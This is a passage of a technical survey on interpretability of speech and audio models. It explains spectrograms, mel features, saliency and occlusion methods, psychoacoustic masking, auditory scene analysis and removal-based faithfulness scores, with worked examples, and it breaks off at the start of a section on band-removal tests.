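# Interpretability for speech and audio models: whether methods made for images give faithful accounts of models that hear

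## How audio models take in sound, and what an explanation of them is

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A speech or audio model takes in a recording and may produce a label such as "dog bark", a transcript, a judgement that a voice is synthetic, or a spoken reply. Researchers borrowed most of their tools for explaining these models from computer vision, where an explanation is usually a picture with the important regions highlighted. It is an open question how well these tools explain audio models.

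The question becomes practical when someone has to audit a voice agent, a system that converses by speech and can act for the caller. If two people ask the agent the same thing in the same words and one gets a less helpful answer, the auditor has to find out what in the sound made the difference. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *The Voice Behind the Words*. They used voice cloning to put 40 questions into 12 voices, one male-presenting and one female-presenting for each of six English accents, with and without hesitations, and played the 960 recordings to three models that take speech directly. A language model then rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. Answers to the Eastern European female voice averaged 3.15 and answers to the Southern British female voice 3.62, but accent alone had no significant effect on these ratings. However, 18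 human raters, who picked the best and worst of four answers at a time, ranked answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below answers to US English.

Misheard words probably don't explain the accent effect in two of the three models, which transcribed all the accents about equally well. But each combination of accent and gender had only one cloned speaker, so the effect of accent can't be separated from that of the speaker's identity or any traces left by the cloning, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge. Speaking rate may also contribute. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), playing speech a quarter faster or slower introduced noticeably more bias into models' answers than changing the volume by half. The accent effect also appears in real recordings. *VIBE* (2026) compared models on two collections of them, and the ranking of models by accent bias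 was largely the same in both (a rank correlation of 0.76). Comparisons like these can show that the voice matters, but to learn which property of it matters, an auditor needs to know what the model receives.

### From waveform to spectrogram

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at regular intervals. Speech models commonly use 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. Capturing a wave requires at least two samples per cycle, so this rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone networks transmit only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, according to Stanford University's *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, so an agent on a phone line doesn't receive the frequencies between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz that a good microphone would pick up.

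Few speech models use the list of samples, the waveform, as it stands. Most take a spectrogram, a table of sound energy by time and frequency that people usually draw as a picture. The standard way to compute one is the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each window. Aalto University's *Spectrogram and the STFT* gives it as

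$$X(h,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w_n\,x_{h+n}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,kn}{N}\right)$$

Here *x* is the list of samples, *h* the sample at which the window starts, *N* the window's length in samples, and *w* a set of weights that fades the window out at its edges. The exponential term is a wave that completes *k* cycles within the window. Multiplying the weighted samples by this wave and adding up the products measures how much of the wave is present in that part of the recording.

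The window's length sets the resolution in both time and frequency, because the spacing between measured frequencies is the sampling rate divided by *N*, the number of samples in the window. At 16,000 samples per second, a 25-millisecond window holds 400 samples, so the frequencies are 16,000 / 400 = 40 Hz apart. Middle C and the C sharp above it differ by less than 16 Hz, so a window this short cannot separate them when they sound together. An exercise in MIT's *Short Time Fourier Transform* requires frequencies accurate to 5 Hz, which takes a window of about 100 milliseconds, and in that time a speaker may have moved on to the next speech sound. Speech engineers therefore settle for short windows. DSPRelated's *Classic Spectrograms* justifies 20 milliseconds on the grounds that the window will typically contain only one speech sound but still cover two cycles of a voice as low as 100 Hz.

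Each value *X(h,k)* is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of that frequency in that window, and its phase is the position of the frequency component within its cycle. The familiar spectrogram image shows only the magnitude, on a decibel scale. One can recover the waveform exactly from the magnitudes and phases of the overlapping windows, but has to estimate the phases if only the magnitudes were kept.

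Some features of speech are easy to find in the picture. The pitch of a voice appears as a comb of evenly spaced horizontal lines, and the burst of a /p/ or /t/ as a vertical line. The broad bands that drift up and down are formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, and the lowest two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. In an audio demonstration on Aalto University's page, the words remain clear when noise replaces the comb, but the comb alone is a buzz without words. Words and voice generally do not separate this neatly, because formants also differ from speaker to speaker. The cells of the table that distinguish one vowel from another therefore also contain information about who is talking. If an explanation highlights a formant, the auditor still does not know whether the model used the vowel or the speaker's identity. Hearing also groups and hides sounds in ways that the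 picture does not show.

### Mel bands and what they discard

Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. The mel scale approximates this with the formula

$$m = 1127\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. A step from 100 to 200 Hz covers 133 mels, while a step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers only 15. To make a mel-spectrogram, software adds up the energy in bands that are evenly spaced in mels, typically 80 or 128 of them, and takes the logarithm of each sum.

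Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, for example, takes in audio in 30-second pieces at 16,000 samples per second (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). It divides each piece into 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, and each window into 80 mel bands, so 480,000 samples become a table of 3,000 time steps by 80 bands. The network's first layers then halve the number of time steps, so each internal position stands for 20 milliseconds.

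Nobody can turn such a table back into the original sound exactly. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition*, set out why. Leaving the logarithm aside, a mel-spectrogram *Y* is

$$Y = A\,|S|$$

where |*S*| is the table of magnitudes and *A* is the matrix of mel filters. The bars around *S* mark the first loss, that of phase. The second loss is in *A*. In one common setting it reduces 513 frequencies to 80 bands, and 80 equations cannot determine 513 unknowns. The best substitute for an inverse is the pseudo-inverse *A*†, which splits the magnitudes into two parts:

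$$|S| = A^{\dagger}A\,|S| + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\,|S|$$

The mel bands determine the first part. Multiplying the second part by *A* gives zero, so two sounds that differ only in that part have the same mel-spectrogram and give the model identical input. In this setting, the second part has at least 433 dimensions at every time step.

To turn a mel-spectrogram back into audio, engineers use a neural vocoder, a network that generates a waveform. *Back to Mel* (2026) points out that the vocoder has to infer the phase from what it learned about speech in training. The speech-enhancement system in that paper decodes the same mel spectrum from two different starting assumptions about phase and obtains two candidate waveforms. If someone computes an explanation on a mel-spectrogram and then plays it as sound, part of what the listener hears therefore comes from the vocoder.

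### Other forms of input

Some models, such as the widely used speech encoder wav2vec 2.0, learn directly from the raw waveform. The first layers of wav2vec 2.0 take the place of the Fourier transform used in other models. Learnable front ends fall between these two approaches, since they keep the general form of a filter bank but adjust the filters during training.

Speech-based language models often receive audio as tokens, the units a language model processes in sequence. An encoder network turns each short stretch of audio into a vector. The language model may take those vectors as they are (continuous tokens), or the encoder may first replace each one with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook (discrete tokens). An explanation can either stop at scores for how much each token matters or trace those scores back through the encoder to the sound. Tracing them back through discrete tokens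 requires an approximation, because picking the nearest entry is an abrupt step with no useful gradient.

### The kinds of model

Sound classifiers assign labels to recordings. Triantafyllopoulos, Tsangko and colleagues (2024), in *Computer Audition*, distinguish several versions of the task: classifying a whole scene, tagging every sound in a clip, and detecting when each sound starts and stops. The largest tagging dataset, Google's AudioSet, has ten-second clips from YouTube and more than 500 classes. Engineers built the first deep sound classifiers by feeding spectrograms to networks designed for photographs, such as ResNet and VGG. Explanation methods for images ran on these classifiers without modification, which partly explains why the field adopted them so readily. A deepfake detector is also a classifier, with one label for genuine human speech and another for synthetic or manipulated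 speech.

Many speech recognizers, including Whisper, produce text one token at a time, and each new token depends on both the audio and the text so far. The cause of a word may therefore lie outside the recording. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper models in development tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for speakers, because many training transcripts included speakers' names even though the audio rarely held enough information to determine them.

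Audio-language models take audio and text as input and answer in free-form language. They can describe a recording, answer questions about it or follow spoken instructions.

Engineers build voice agents in two ways. In a cascaded agent, a recognizer transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a synthesizer speaks the reply. In the other design, a single speech-to-speech model does all of this without a transcript in between. The transcript normally removes paralinguistic cues, meaning information in the voice beyond the words, such as emotion, age, accent or hesitation. It also gives an auditor something to inspect when two callers get differently worded replies. If their transcripts are the same and the language model receives nothing else, the voice cannot have influenced the wording, and the difference must come from chance in how the language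 model picks its words. If the transcripts differ, the auditor should look at the recognizer. A speech-to-speech model keeps the paralinguistic cues, which can make it better at conversation, but the auditor then has to look for their influence inside the network or in its behaviour.

### Saliency maps

The most common explanation of an audio model is a saliency map, also called an attribution map. It gives every part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to a particular output. On a spectrogram, the map looks like a second image laid over the original. Methods differ in how they calculate the scores.

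The plain gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when one cell of the spectrogram changes slightly. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, but the resulting maps tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging the gradients from many copies of the input, each with different random noise added.

Integrated gradients compares the recording with a baseline, an input that is supposed to contain nothing of interest. The method moves from the baseline *x′* to the real input *x* in small steps and accumulates the gradient of the output *f* along the way:

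$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the recording and its output for the baseline. They depend on the baseline, and there is no obvious choice for sound. Digital silence, quiet noise and a spectrogram of average energy are all defensible.

Grad-CAM works at an intermediate layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the output with respect to its activations, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and stretches the result to the size of the input. The stretched map is coarse, so one highlighted patch may span several harmonics or speech sounds.

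Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. At each layer, fixed rules divide a unit's share among the units that fed into it, until the whole score has been assigned to the input. Different rules produce different maps, and rules that suit one network may not suit another.

Shapley-based methods score the parts of a recording using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. A part's score is the average change in the output when that part is added to those already present, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added. With *d* parts there are 2^*d* combinations, so in practice people group cells into larger regions and compute only a sample of the combinations.

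Occlusion, the most direct approach, removes part of the sound, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) describes an elaborate version for speech recognition and translation. The method divides the spectrogram into patches of similar energy, using an algorithm made for segmenting images. It then blanks out random sets of patches and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift each time. A patch's score is the average shift over all the runs in which it was missing. The method also produces a second map, over the words already written, to cover cases where a word's cause lies in the text. Blanking out a patch sets its cells to zero, which in a spectrogram normalized this way is the average energy of the utterance, so the patch takes on average loudness rather than silence.

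Amortized methods train a second network to produce the map in one pass. They are fast once trained, but the map depends on what the second network learned.

### Feature visualization

A saliency map concerns one recording and one output. Feature visualization concerns a unit inside the network, and it consists of finding or synthesizing inputs that activate the unit strongly. The simplest way is to search a dataset for the strongest examples. These can be ambiguous, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, observe: if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. The alternative is to synthesize an input. One starts from random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the unit's activation *a*:

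$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where ε is the size of the step. Without further constraints the result is often meaningless to a person, even though it activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty or a generative network that keeps the input close to natural examples. The result then owes something to the network under study and something to the constraint. In audio there is a further difficulty if the synthesized input is a mel-spectrogram, since nobody can hear it until a vocoder has filled in the rest.

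### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model uses, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Fucci and colleagues treat these as separate properties and evaluate them separately. A hypothetical case shows why this is necessary. Suppose a voice agent gives vague answers to a caller with a strong accent, but the cause is a faint hum on the line, which was common in low-quality training recordings. A correct saliency map would highlight the hum, a thin band at 100 Hz, and a reviewer might well dismiss it as an artifact. A map that highlighted the accented vowels would convince almost anyone, even though it would be wrong. An auditor who trusted it would ask the developer to add more accented speech to the training data, which would not fix the vague answers.

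## Why a spectrogram does not behave like a picture

Explanation methods made for photographs rely on three properties of photographed objects. An object stays the same object wherever it appears in the frame, its parts usually lie next to each other, and it hides whatever is behind it. A sound in a spectrogram has none of these properties, and the spectrogram omits the phase needed to play the sound back. A saliency map may therefore divide a spectrogram in places that have no acoustic meaning, or highlight the right cells and still mislead the reader.

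### Moving a pattern up or down

Both axes of a photograph measure distance, but a spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other. Moving a pattern to the right makes the same sound come later, while moving it up turns it into a different sound.

A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has harmonics at 200, 400, 600 and 800 Hz and so on, all whole multiples of 200. Shifting them all up by 50 Hz puts them at 250, 450, 650 and 850 Hz. They are still 200 Hz apart but no longer multiples of 200, and a steady voice does not produce such a series. A real voice at 250 Hz has harmonics at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 Hz. As Wyse (2017) points out in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, raising the pitch therefore stretches the pattern as well as moving it.

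A logarithmic frequency axis would solve this problem, because multiplying every frequency by 1.25 would move every harmonic by the same distance. The mel scale only partly solves it. When the pitch rises from 200 to 250 Hz, the first harmonic moves up by 61 mels and the tenth by 191. In a spectrogram with 80 mel bands reaching 8,000 Hz, the first harmonic moves less than two rows and the tenth moves more than five.

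Listeners are very sensitive to these relations. In *Inharmonic speech reveals the role of harmonicity in the cocktail party problem*, Popham, Boebinger and colleagues (2018) resynthesized spoken sentences with the third harmonic slightly out of tune and asked people whether they heard one sound or two. Once the harmonic was off by about 2%, listeners reliably heard two, and the stray harmonic sounded like a faint whistle accompanying the speech. For a voice at 200 Hz, the third harmonic is at 600 Hz, so 2% is 12 Hz. The rows of a spectrogram with 25-millisecond windows are 40 Hz apart, so this shift may be hard to see in the picture.

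The difference between the axes can also distort the scores that some explanation methods calculate. Grad-CAM, for example, gives each filter a single weight, averaged over all positions. This is reasonable for photographs, where a wheel is evidence of a car anywhere in the frame. In a spectrogram, a rising line could be evidence for a class at 300 Hz and against it at 5,000 Hz. The positive and negative contributions would then partly cancel in the average, and the map would understate a filter that matters at both frequencies.

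### One sound in many rows

A dog in a photograph covers one connected region, but a single sound in a spectrogram can cover many separate ones. A voice at 200 Hz, for example, can have 40 harmonics up to 8,000 Hz, with gaps between them. Regions of a spectrogram that look alike may also be unrelated. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares two patches of grass in opposite corners of a photograph with two similar textures in a spectrogram, one below 50 Hz and one above 16,000 Hz. The patches of grass are probably part of the same lawn, but the similarity between the textures is unlikely to mean anything.

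A compact highlighted patch therefore rarely corresponds to anything a listener hears. Suppose a map highlights a tenth of a second of the 200 Hz voice between 900 and 1,300 Hz. The patch contains two harmonics, at 1,000 and 1,200 Hz, and on its own would probably sound like a short beep. A reviewer who sees it over a vowel may conclude that the model used the vowel, although the patch is only a small part of what makes the vowel recognizable.

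McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that cutting a spectrogram into patches of random size and position, as some image methods do with photographs, has no physical justification. They make an exception for slices of time that span all frequencies. These slices keep a sound's frequencies together, but they also group it with any other sounds that occur at the same time.

### Sounds add where objects cover each other

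Almost every pixel of a photograph belongs to one object, the one in front. Wyse calls sounds transparent, meaning that several can have energy in the same cell of a spectrogram. *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis* explains that most natural sounds cover a wide range of frequencies and that their waves combine in the air before they reach the ear.

Suppose two sources contribute the complex values *a* and *b* to one cell. The power in the cell is then

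$$|a+b|^2 = |a|^2 + |b|^2 + 2\,|a|\,|b|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the difference between their phases. Over many cells with unrelated phases, the last term averages out and the powers simply add. If the second source is 10 dB weaker than the first, its power is a tenth as large, and the total rises by

$$10\log_{10}(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.41\ \text{dB}$$

Adding a source 10 dB weaker than another raises the average power by only 0.41 dB. According to McLoughlin and colleagues, the audio editor Audacity colors its spectrograms on a scale from −100 dB (black) to −20 dB (white), so this change is about half a percent of the range, too little to notice. In a single cell, the total can be anywhere from 3.3 dB below the stronger source to 2.4 dB above it, depending on the phases. The weaker source therefore appears as a slight irregularity in the stronger one, with no outline of its own. It is visible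 separately only where the stronger source leaves gaps, such as between harmonics or in pauses.

A saliency map gives each spectrogram cell a single score, which it cannot divide among the sounds that overlap there. For example, a 100 Hz hum on a phone line may have overtones at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, where a 200 Hz voice also has its harmonics. If the model reacts to the hum's overtones and the map correctly highlights those rows, a reviewer will still see the voice highlighted. Blanking out the rows would not show which sound the model used, since it removes both.

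### Phase

The missing phases become a problem when someone wants to hear the highlighted part of a spectrogram. One solution, used in *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022), is to borrow the phases of the original recording. But those phases belong to the whole mixture. In a cell where another source is 10 dB stronger than the highlighted one, the mixture's phase is always within about 18 degrees of the stronger source's, so the weaker source is played back with roughly the timing of the stronger one.

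A spectrogram with a patch removed usually matches no recording, whereas a photograph with a gray square painted on it is still a possible image. When 25-millisecond windows start every 10 milliseconds, each shares 15 milliseconds with the next, so adjacent columns of the spectrogram partly describe the same samples and constrain each other. To turn an edited spectrogram back into sound, software has to find a waveform whose spectrogram comes close. The most common method, the Griffin-Lim algorithm, converts back and forth between waveform and spectrogram many times. Wyse notes that it sometimes converges on a poor solution.

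For models that learn from the waveform, such as wav2vec 2.0, the input includes phase. A waveform-based detector could in principle recognize synthetic speech by its phases, but a saliency map drawn over a magnitude spectrogram could not show this because the spectrogram omits phase.

These differences have caused problems when researchers used image methods to generate sound. Wyse applied style transfer, which combines the content of one image with the texture of another, to spectrograms using a network trained on photographs. The spectrograms combined in visually interesting ways, but the sounds were far less convincing than the equivalent images. A network whose filters moved only along the time axis, trained on 2,000 environmental recordings, avoided the audible artifacts. That network differed in both training and design, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped. *Applying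 Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019) similarly reports that textures made with filters that move along both axes look right but make little sense to the ear, and feature visualization carries the same risk.

### What one sound hides from a listener

A spectrogram also differs from a picture when a person checks an explanation by listening, because the ear does not pick up everything in the spectrogram equally well. Sound makes a membrane in the inner ear vibrate, and each frequency moves it most at a particular place, so the ear works like a row of overlapping filters. The width of each filter is called a critical band. Researchers can measure it by playing noise at a constant level and widening its range of frequencies. The loudness stays the same until the range exceeds the critical band, then increases.

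Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, put the width at about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz and at about 20% of the center frequency above that. For the voice at 200 Hz, neighboring harmonics begin to share a band at around 1,000 Hz. Later measurements led to a different formula for the width, which *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation* gives as

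$$\text{ERB} = 24.7\,(0.00437 f + 1)$$

where *f* is the center frequency in hertz and ERB stands for equivalent rectangular bandwidth. This formula moves the point to about 1,600 Hz. In either case, a spectrogram with 40 Hz rows draws the higher harmonics as separate lines although a listener does not normally hear them separately. Many mel-spectrograms are also finer than the ear, with 80 bands below 8,000 Hz where Painter and Spanias list 25 critical bands for the whole audible range.

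Within a critical band, a strong sound can make a weaker one inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. The masking threshold, the level below which the weaker sound disappears, depends on which sound is a tone and which is noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias describe, a band of noise at 80 dB just hid a tone at 76 dB, 4 dB lower. In another, a tone at 80 dB hid a band of noise only when the noise was down to 56 dB, 24 dB lower. Judging by these figures, a tone 10 dB below a noise is inaudible, while a noise 10 dB below a tone is easy to hear. Either one raises the total level by 0.41 dB, so a reviewer can't tell from the brightness of the cells which of the two a listener would notice.

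Auditory masking also spreads to neighboring bands, and further towards high frequencies than low. A loud sound can mask other sounds for 1 or 2 milliseconds before it and for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it, which is 5 to 30 columns of a spectrogram with 10-millisecond steps.

Engineers calculate masking thresholds for audio compression formats such as mp3, which save space by storing inaudible detail less precisely. The simpler of two models in the MPEG-1 standard, which Painter and Spanias go through in detail, takes five steps:

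1. It computes the spectrum of a short window and converts it to sound levels, on an assumption about how loudly the listener will play the recording.
2. It looks for peaks at least 7 dB above their surroundings and treats them as tones. The remaining energy in each critical band counts as one noise.
3. It drops tones and noises too weak to hear even in silence, and where two lie within half a critical band of each other it keeps the stronger.
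4. For each one that remains, it calculates how much that sound raises the threshold at nearby frequencies.
5. It adds these contributions, as powers, to the threshold of hearing in silence.

With all thresholds in decibels, the last step is

$$T(f) = 10\log_{10}\Big(10^{T_q(f)/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j(f)/10}\Big)$$

where *T*<sub>q</sub> is the threshold in silence and *T*<sub>j</sub> the contribution of the *j*-th tone or noise.

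A psychoacoustic model estimates the masking threshold for an average listener. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* points out that the software has no information about the volume setting or the quality of the loudspeaker, so practical models often use cautious assumptions. A neural network has no masking threshold unless it has learned something like one. Energy below the human threshold is still in its input, and attackers can place perturbations there that people do not hear.

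Perceptual compression can also make ordinary recordings differ in ways listeners can't hear. Virtually all digital media devices now include it, according to *Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre, Quackenbush and Kim, 2025). If a deepfake detector were trained on genuine mp3 files and synthetic recordings that had never been compressed, it could learn to recognize the compression. A faithful map would then highlight spectrogram cells in which a reviewer hears nothing unusual, and the reviewer might wrongly reject the map.

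### Speech that listeners fill in

People also hear speech sounds that are absent from the recording, an effect called phonemic restoration. *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* recounts a well-known experiment in which Richard Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Listeners reported that every speech sound was present and could not say exactly where the cough had come. The effect does not occur if silence replaces the missing sound. The sound people hear can also depend on what comes later. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives the example of "deli" followed by a burst of noise and then either "ery" or "eration", which listeners complete as "delivery" or "deliberation".

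Restoration can make speech easier to understand. *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech* describes an older experiment in which filling gaps of a third of a second with noise as loud as the speech raised the intelligibility of sentences by 15%, and a different experiment that found no benefit from noise for lists of unrelated words. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* used recordings from the surface of the cortex to show that auditory areas restored the missing sound while the person was hearing the word. Earlier activity in a left frontal language area predicted which word the person would report.

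A reviewer who hears a clear "s" in the excerpt that supposedly caused a model's output may have filled in that sound themselves. This restoration also affects any method that removes part of a recording, because listeners tend to fill in a gap that contains noise but not a silent one. A speech recognizer that has learned which words usually follow each other may also react differently to noise and silence.

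### How hearing sorts a mixture

Despite all this overlap, people can usually follow one voice in a crowded room. The psychologist Albert Bregman called the process that makes this possible auditory scene analysis, and set out a theory of it in a 1990 book of that name. He compares the task to standing at the ends of two narrow canals that lead off a lake and working out from the waves alone which boats and swimmers are on the lake. The process sorts sound elements into groups called streams, and a listener hears the elements in each stream as belonging together.

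Hearing uses several cues to group sounds, which Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues (2026) review in *Auditory scene analysis in music*. Components that start within a few tens of milliseconds of each other tend to fuse into one event, and so do components whose frequencies are multiples of a common fundamental. Continuity links events over time, so a saxophone line seems to carry on behind a drum beat that briefly covers it. When a sound suddenly becomes more complex, listeners tend to hear the earlier sound continuing and treat the rest as a new one, which *Predictability effects in auditory scene analysis* calls the old-plus-new heuristic. Bregman distinguished such automatic cues from knowledge of particular sounds, for example of a language or a style of music.

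Auditory streams need not match physical sources. Siedenburg and colleagues mention a Bach suite in which one cello produces three streams, and a jazz recording in which a trumpet and two saxophones blend into one stream.

Popham and colleagues tested how much harmonicity helps people understand real speech. They shifted each harmonic by a different random amount and kept the overall shape of the spectrum, which carries the words. People understood single words in quiet about as well as before, but they understood fewer when two talkers spoke at once. Steady noise made normal and altered speech harder to understand by the same amount, whereas a babble of 20 voices affected the altered speech more. Harmonicity therefore seems to help listeners decide which pieces of sound belong to which talker, although the effect was modest. For an explanation method, this means the importance of a relation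 between rows can depend on what else is in the recording. A map that scores rows one at a time cannot represent such a relation.

Computer systems for separating sounds have used the same cues. *A comparison of several computational auditory scene analysis (CASA) techniques* describes a typical design, which first computes a time-frequency table and then groups its cells by pitch, onset and continuity. A common target for such systems is the ideal binary time-frequency mask, which keeps the cells where the wanted source is stronger than everything else and removes the others:

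$$M(t,f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(t,f) - N(t,f) > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *S* is the level of the wanted source in decibels, *N* is the level of all the other sound, and *c* is a fixed margin, often 0 dB. The mask is called ideal because computing it requires the separate recordings. The method works fairly well because speech leaves many cells nearly empty, so one source often dominates, and because a much stronger sound tends to make a weaker one in the same band inaudible anyway.

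The ideal binary time-frequency mask treats sound like a photograph, with the stronger source covering the weaker one. It marks where the dog bark or the alarm is, which may differ from what the model uses, so it is a flawed reference for judging saliency maps. The mask leaves out a source that is 10 dB weaker in a cell, even if the model uses it. It can also include too much. Parekh and colleagues note that a classifier may rely on only part of a sound, so a good explanation need not contain the whole alarm.

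### The case for treating it as a picture

Despite these differences, people and networks can both extract information from spectrograms. According to McLoughlin and colleagues, Victor Zue and Ron Cole had shown by the late 1970s that a person could recognize speech by looking at a spectrogram. A highlighted spectrogram can therefore inform a trained phonetician even if it means little to anyone else.

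Networks designed for images also do well on sound. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (2016) reported leading results in music tagging and in telling speech from music. It argued that spectrograms suit these networks because neighboring cells are related and the label may depend on a few local features. But it also found that tracing a network's features back to a spectrogram did not necessarily give an intuitive explanation, and proposed turning the features into sound. Building harmonic structure into the network doesn't seem to be necessary. According to *Music Classification* (2021), a design that did so performed about as well as ordinary ones. One likely reason is that the later layers combine information from many rows and can learn which rows belong together.

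Segmenting a spectrogram like an image can also work better than the physical argument suggests. Fucci and colleagues divide each spectrogram into patches of three sizes, which tend to follow the formants, and describe the resulting maps as phonetically interpretable. For clear speech from one person, this answers the objection that the patches are arbitrary. In a mixture, a patch of similar energy can still contain two voices, and each patch gets its own score even if the model responds only to several patches together.

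The psychology of human hearing need not apply to the model. If a network doesn't group harmonics, an explanation that presents them as one voice will make sense to a person but misrepresent the network. An explanation that highlights an odd little patch at 1,100 Hz might be correct. Model metamers, synthesized sounds that a model treats as equal to natural ones, provide one way to check how far a network's hearing differs from ours.

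Some networks do come to resemble human listeners. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* reports a harmonicity experiment on both people and a model trained for selective listening. Both did well with a single altered voice and worse when a second talker was present, and whispered speech caused the most trouble. Siedenburg and colleagues suggest this might happen more widely because grouping rules reflect regularities in the sounds of the world, which a system trained on those sounds can also learn. A model trained to separate talkers benefits more from learning them than one trained to label ten-second clips.

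Theory is enough to establish what a given explanation format can express. For any model that takes magnitude spectrograms, one score per cell cannot show which of two overlapping sources mattered, however the score is computed. But an auditor has to test whether a particular model relies on harmonicity, on energy that people do not hear, or on a single formant. For harmonicity, the auditor can alter the harmonics as Popham and colleagues did, leaving the words intact, and check whether the model's output changes.

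## Testing saliency maps by removing parts of the sound

Anyone who can run the model can check a saliency map by removing parts of the sound. If the highlighted cells of a spectrogram produced the output, removing them should change the output much more than removing the same number of other cells. Keeping only the highlighted cells should leave the output roughly unchanged. Researchers score explanation methods by how well their maps meet these expectations. They can compute the scores for any recording because they don't need to know what the model ought to use. However, the scores depend on how they remove the sound and what they replace it with.

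### The scores

Let *X* be the spectrogram of a recording and *f(X)* the probability that a classifier gives to the class it chose for the full recording. Let *M* be a time-frequency mask made from the saliency map, with values near 1 in important cells and near 0 elsewhere. Then *M* ⊙ *X*, the product cell by cell, keeps the highlighted part, and (1 − *M*) ⊙ *X* keeps the rest. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, bring together the scores most relevant here, each an average over *N* recordings:

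$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n}\frac{\max\big(0,\;f(X_n)-f(M_n\odot X_n)\big)}{f(X_n)}$$

$$\text{average increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(M_n\odot X_n)>f(X_n)\big]$$

$$\text{input fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat c(M_n\odot X_n)=\hat c(X_n)\big]$$

$$\text{faithfulness on spectra}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big(f(X_n)-f\big((1-M_n)\odot X_n\big)\Big)$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *ĉ* is the class the model ranks first. A good map has a low average drop and high values on the other three scores. The first three scores concern the highlighted part alone, and the last concerns what remains after it is removed.

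Suppose a classifier recognizes a dog bark in two recordings with these probabilities:

| | Full recording | Highlighted part only | Rest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Recording 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Confidence falls by a quarter in the first recording and does not fall in the second, so the average drop is 12.5%. It rises in one of the two recordings, so the average increase is 50%. Input fidelity is 1, because a class with more than half the probability must rank first. Faithfulness on spectra is the average of 0.50 and 0.05, or 0.275.

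In the second recording, the highlighted part is enough for a confident answer, but so is the rest, perhaps because the dog barked twice. This map would get excellent scores on a test of the highlighted part alone. If either bark is enough, removing them one at a time changes nothing, so simple occlusion would mark both as unimportant. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes such redundancy as one of several ways parts of an input interact. Parts can also be complementary, with a larger effect together than their separate effects combined, and some parts lower the model's confidence.

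Deletion and insertion curves test how well a saliency map ranks cells by importance. As *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes them, a deletion test removes cells in order of importance, fills the gaps from an uninformative baseline and records the probability at each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds cells in the same order. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 as each further quarter of the cells is removed, the area under the deletion curve is 0.26. If it instead falls to 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, the area is 0.44, which indicates a worse ranking.

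A map that highlights everything does well on several of these scores. Paissan and colleagues tested one on recordings with added white noise. Its average drop was 0, its input fidelity was 1, and its faithfulness on spectra was 0.34, slightly above the 0.33 of their own method. It did badly only on average increase, where it scored 0. Their own time-frequency masks had an average value of 0.06, so they had nearly the same effect while removing far less. A removal score therefore means little without the size of the highlighted area.

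### Removing one frequency band at a time

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, applied a removal test to four widely used methods. They used noisy recordings of 14 types of machine, from fans and gearboxes to toy trains, and an existing convolutional network that detects faults. The network learns only from normal recordings and gives each new recording an anomaly score based on how far its internal representation of that recording is from those of the normal ones.

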